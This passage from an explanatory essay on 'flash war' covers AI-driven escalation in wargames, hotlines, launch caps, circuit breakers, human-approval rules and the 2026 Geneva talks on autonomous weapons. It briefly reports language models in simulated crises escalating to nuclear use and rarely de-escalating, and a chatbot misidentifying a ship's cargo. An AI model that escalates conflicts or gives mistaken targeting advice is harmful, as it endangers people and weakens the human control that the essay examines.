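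The danger from a model's advice depends on what people do with it. As with false alarms, automation bias could lead people to accept bad recommendations they would once have rejected, even if the model had not changed. Payne's games recorded the model's choices but had no human leaders to accept or reject them.

Payne did not have people play the same games as the models, so his results cannot show whether people would have been more restrained under those rules. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson accept this but expect people and AI to make more decisions together, so they want to study the models too. A useful next step would be to give human teams advice from different models and compare their decisions with those of teams that get no AI advice.

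Games with human players also have weaknesses. Lin-Greenberg warns that players may take more risks than they would in reality, because nobody dies and time is compressed. League and Dawson add that games tend to encourage players to act when a real government might wait. Lamparth and colleagues note that earlier American attempts to replace human players with computer programs produced more nuclear use. Simulated players therefore tended to escalate before language models existed.

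The results are even less informative about fielded weapons. A ship's defensive gun follows rules about what to shoot and when, and does not have to interpret a briefing, consider its reputation or choose between a protest and a nuclear strike. Payne's games are closer to the fictional war of 2018, in which software advised leaders on both sides, than to a flash war in the strict sense.

### Has anyone tested speed alone?

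None of these experiments changed the speed of machines while keeping everything else the same.

| Study | Players | Games | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RAND** | people | 1 | nothing |
| **Lin-Greenberg** | 28 people | 7 | whether the aircraft had a crew |
| **Lamparth and colleagues** | 214 people | 48 | weapon accuracy, crew training, China's attitude |
| **Lamparth and colleagues** | 3 language models | 80 per setup | the same, plus instructions and other settings |
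| **Payne** | 3 language models | 21 | opponents, scenarios and deadlines |
| **League and Dawson** | language models | a few per version | weapons and goals |

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes another set of games from early 2023. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the researchers randomly varied how much players knew about a rival's use of AI. This could show how people respond to uncertainty about a fast opponent, but varying what players know is different from varying the opponent's speed.

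Payne's results bear more directly on response gain. The opposing model de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of actions that involved actual nuclear use. The models often failed to damp an exchange, at least under rules that rewarded escalation. But each turn ended only when both models had finished, so a faster model had no advantage and nobody had to intervene before the next move.

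A fairly simple experiment could test the effect of speed. Two teams of officers would supervise automated weapons that always responded to an attack in the same way, and researchers would change only the time between responses, from ten minutes to one minute to one second. They would count how often the officers stopped the exchange and measure the damage done before it stopped. If the flash war argument is right, shortening the interval should greatly increase the damage when the response gain is above 1, but have little or no effect when it is well below 1.

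## What could keep a fast crisis under human control?

Governments began building safeguards against unwanted war long before anyone wrote about flash war. Most safeguards address only one cause of such a war. A hotline can help clear up a false alarm, but it does little for a government that expects to lose its missiles to a first strike. A limit on how many drones may return fire would not have stopped a chatbot from misidentifying a Chinese ship's cargo.

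### Less to gain from striking first

The most dependable remedy for first-strike fear is for a government to hide or harden its own forces, because it can do so without anyone's agreement. The five oldest nuclear powers all have missile submarines, and India is building up a fleet. Russia and China also move missiles on trucks. Better enemy tracking could undo these measures.

Limits on threatening weapons usually need a treaty, and several important ones have not lasted. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These included the American Pershing II, which Soviet leaders feared could hit their command posts within about ten minutes. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. START II, signed in 1993, would have removed multiple warheads from land-based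 missiles, which favoured the attacker in the missile exchange described earlier. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002, a day after the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences.

A comparable limit for automated forces might keep swarms away from an enemy's nuclear command posts and warning radars. Inspectors could not verify it, because a state can change its target list in seconds, but a state could still adopt the limit alone. If its software could not propose these sites as targets and only senior officials could add them, a fast conventional campaign would be less likely to destroy them before anyone had considered the consequences. The enemy would have no proof beforehand, but during the war it would see which of its sites were still standing.

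### Catching a false alarm in time

Separate satellites and radars helped American officers reject the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. That protection will be weaker if one AI model interprets both kinds of data, since a single flaw could make both reports wrong in the same way. Separate analysis costs money and may be slower, but it requires no negotiation.

Rivals can also notify each other of possible threats and planned missile launches. Under a 1971 agreement, Washington and Moscow must notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. Since 1988, they have also had to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. In 2005, India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. These notices help only if they reach the officers monitoring the warning systems.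 Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch probably did not reach Russia's radar operators.

At the end of 1999, Russian officers joined American ones at a base in Colorado to watch missile-warning data together, in case computers mishandled the change to the year 2000. The following June, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but disputes over matters such as taxes and liability held it up, and it never opened. Even if the centre had opened, a Russian denial would have proved little when American sensors showed a Russian attack, because a real attacker would deny it too. Shared data would have helped more with a research rocket or a launch by a third country, when neither side had a reason to lie.

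Governments have had more success setting up hotlines. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct link. It carried text instead of voice, which gave leaders time to think before they replied and allowed time for translation.

A hotline also works only if officials are willing to use it. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which came down about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan without killing anyone. Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once, although the two armies had a hotline. India publicly admitted the mistake two days later. In February 2023 China declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Some Chinese officials suspect that crisis links encourage American forces to take more risks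 near China. A phone call also takes minutes at best, so it can stop the second stage of a flash war but probably not the first.

### Giving up launch on warning

If a government always waits for warheads to land before it retaliates, a sensor fault alone cannot cause it to start a nuclear war. Bruce Blair and others proposed several ways to adopt this policy. A government can remove the option of launching before warheads land from its war plans, which is quick but almost impossible for outsiders to check. It can also make its missiles slower to fire, for example by storing the warheads separately, which inspectors could confirm. Britain, which relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear force, has for decades kept its missiles at several days' notice to fire.

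Critics reply that waiting may invite a disabling attack. If an enemy knows that the missiles will stay in their silos until its warheads arrive, it can count on hitting them there, and it may also kill the people who would order retaliation.

The risk of waiting to launch silo-based missiles depends on the rest of a country's force. About 70 per cent of deployed American warheads are on submarines, and those at sea could retaliate even if every silo were destroyed. China has hundreds of new silos and fewer warheads at sea, so it would risk more by waiting. Both countries would also need protected communications and a clear line of succession, so that orders still reached the submarines.

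Making missiles slower to launch also creates a race to get them ready again. Suppose A and B each need 24 hours to put the warheads back on their missiles. If A starts at midnight and B notices and starts at six in the morning, A will have armed missiles for six hours while B has none. The fear of mobilising late in 1914 was similar. Submarines on patrol would make the gap less dangerous. Changing only the war plans and leaving the missiles ready to fire would avoid the race, but the enemy would have to guess whether their owner would wait.

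The case for waiting is strong for the United States, because its 2022 nuclear review concluded that it did not rely on launching under attack. The case is weaker for a country with few hidden missiles, which should probably hide more missiles first.

### Caps, pauses and expiry dates

Suppose two sides, A and B, have drones that answer every attack after one second with an attack twice as large, and A opens with ten drones. If each side has 10,000, both will have launched all of them within 11 seconds. Now suppose A's commanders cap their system at 50 launches, after which a person must authorise any more. A sends 10, B answers with 20, A sends its other 40, and B answers with 80. The exchange then ends because A has reached its cap and B has no new attack to answer.

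| | Launched by A | Launched by B |
|---|---|---|
| **No cap** | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Only A has a cap of 50** | 50 | 100 |
| **Both have a cap of 50** | 50 | 50 |

A's cap prevents nearly all the damage, even though B has no cap. But A has to accept twice as many attacks as it makes, and the result depends on B's drones only returning fire. If they exploit a pause instead, A's attack drones will sit idle while B's keep attacking.

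A military circuit breaker needs both sides to cooperate, because no authority above them can impose a halt the way a stock exchange can halt trading. Each side has to stop and believe that the other has stopped too. They could agree that either may call a ten-minute halt with a coded signal. Neither would have to inspect the other's software, because it could see whether the attacks ended. An enemy might still fake the signal or use the ten minutes to reload. A shorter halt would make cheating less rewarding but leave less time to talk.

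No public agreement of this kind exists. India and Pakistan arranged their ceasefire of 10 May 2025 by telephone. By India's account, Pakistan's director general of military operations called at 3.35 p.m., and the two sides agreed to stop fighting at 5 p.m. Automated systems exchanging one attack per second would have carried out 5,100 attacks in those 85 minutes, if they had enough weapons.

Acting alone, A can apply its cap only to the weapons that strike B and leave its interceptors free to fire. Interceptors protect A during a pause and give B little to respond to. A can also set its response gain below 1 and connect fewer weapons to the automatic rule. It might announce that it has a cap but keep the number secret, since an enemy who knew the number could use decoys to exhaust it.

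It is harder to decide what the system should do when nobody answers its request for authority. If it holds fire, the enemy can disable it by jamming the link, but if it carries on, the pause is no safeguard. Ukraine and Russia let drones finish attacks without an operator because jamming kept cutting the link, and armies afraid of losing will probably make the same choice. Holding fire is easier to accept in a crisis that has not yet become a war.

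Limits on time and place have a longer history. The Hague Convention of 1907 banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. A 1996 agreement requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, with a small allowance for failures. In Leys's story, a submersible restarts a war by sinking a Chinese cruiser after a ceasefire. If its permission to attack had expired after seven days, it could have stayed out of contact without restarting the war.

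The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a similar rule. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commanders intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Area limits can fail if an enemy fakes satellite-navigation signals to give the weapon a false position. A clock inside the weapon is harder to falsify. But a time limit measured in days cannot stop an exchange that is over in 11 seconds, so commanders need caps as well.

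### Rules for meetings at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other at sea and sometimes collided. In 1972 the two navies agreed that ships would keep their distance, use common signals and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at each other. Officers from both sides met every year to go through complaints. The agreement was easier to accept because it didn't limit weapons. Serious incidents became less common.

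In 2014, 21 navies around the Pacific, including those of China and the United States, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters. The two countries added their own memorandum later that year. Navies wrote these rules for crews who can talk to one another. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021 that states negotiate a similar agreement for autonomous craft.

Suppose two countries, A and B, agreed that an uncrewed boat must carry a recognisable mark, broadcast a warning at 1,000 metres and turn away at 500. Software might follow these rules more consistently than a nervous crew would. But B could exploit them by driving A's boats away from a disputed reef, one after another, without firing. A would then be tempted to change its software. If the agreement also required yearly meetings, these might be as useful as the distance rules, because officers could show each other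 their records and explain which incidents were malfunctions.

### What a person's approval is worth

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, covering the actions that inform such a decision as well as those that carry it out.

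The statement with China rules out a machine like Kahn's, at least in principle, and gives both governments a basis for further agreement. However, it is not a treaty, it includes no way to verify compliance, and Russia did not take part. It also doesn't cover the software that detects an attack or advises leaders how to respond, so a president could launch because of a false computer warning without violating the statement's wording.

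American law goes little further. In December 2024 Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires "positive human actions." For other weapons, the main rule is still the Pentagon's directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Under the directive, senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons, but some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt, such as guns that protect a crewed ship from missiles.

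In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that tries to make the directive's vague phrase more concrete. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how its weapons selected targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not ban using AI to choose nuclear targets.

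Near-miss reports could be especially useful because little is public about how often such systems fail. But the Arms Control Association notes that the office meant to test these weapons faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate still had differences to settle in December, so the committee's rules were not yet law.

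President Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, June 2026). Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the effort to set it up. A single command could train crews to a common standard and collect lessons from failures, but it would also have an institutional interest in using more autonomous weapons.

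None of these rules guarantees that a person's approval will be a meaningful check when only seconds remain. Suppose officers review 100 computer recommendations to fire, of which 90 concern real attacks and ten are mistakes. With five minutes and a second sensor, they might reject eight of the mistakes and only two of the real attacks. With ten seconds and nothing but the computer's display, they can't tell the mistakes from the real attacks. Approving everything would stop no mistakes, while rejecting one in ten at random would stop about one mistake and leave about nine real attacks unanswered.

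When there are only ten seconds to respond, a person mostly adds delay. Delay can help when two swarms are fighting, because fewer exchanges take place before someone senior finds out, but it can be fatal for a ship under missile attack. Commanders therefore get more control from decisions they make earlier, such as when to switch on an automatic mode, what it may shoot at and how many shots it has. An automatic gun that fires only at objects on a missile's path is less risky than one that also fires at aircraft flying nearby.

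These earlier decisions can go wrong too. In RAND's game, players gave their weapons more autonomy to show resolve. A government could guard against this by requiring a higher headquarters to approve any loosening of the settings during a crisis, while letting any officer on the spot tighten them.

### The talks in Geneva

Most countries want international rules on autonomous weapons. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

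The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish a treaty within a year. A larger group supported a proposal to negotiate one by 2028.

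Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text was weakened during the last night of talks. Løvold reports that a "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words, and they were gone by half past three. The final text asks states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be binding.

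The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement. It keeps the United States and Russia in talks that are due to produce a result within two years, but it lets either country veto that result, and neither had to accept any limit in return.

China's position is less clear. In a 2022 paper it supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that few weapons would qualify. One criterion was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A swarm with an off switch would fall outside the definition, even if it finished its attack before anyone could press the switch. India voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has preferred to keep the subject within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

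The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also calls for limits on all other autonomous weapons, including limits on their targets, how long and over how wide an area they operate, and how much force they use. People would have to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

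The ICRC bases these proposals mainly on protecting civilians and soldiers, though it also mentions the danger of escalation. It reasons that the person who activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, so a commander must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful. That judgment is feasible only if the weapon covers a small area and runs for a short time. The same limits would restrict how far an automated exchange could spread.

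The proposals fit flash war less well in other respects. The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, but two fleets on the open sea could meet that condition and still start a war between their countries. Its paper also leaves out software that only advises people, so it does not address the mistaken report about the Chinese ship. The ban on unpredictable weapons may be the most useful part, since neither side can plan for a weapon that its own commanders don't understand. Armies have a reason to resist it, because a predictable weapon is easier for an enemy to beat.

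Supporters of a treaty could now leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as governments did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China. That ban changed what many armies did and made landmines less respectable even among countries that stayed out. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly restrain their use against people. It would do less to prevent a flash war, because it would not bind two rivals that both stayed out. Those rivals could agree on their own rules, as the American and Soviet navies did in 1972, without waiting for the convention's other 126 members.
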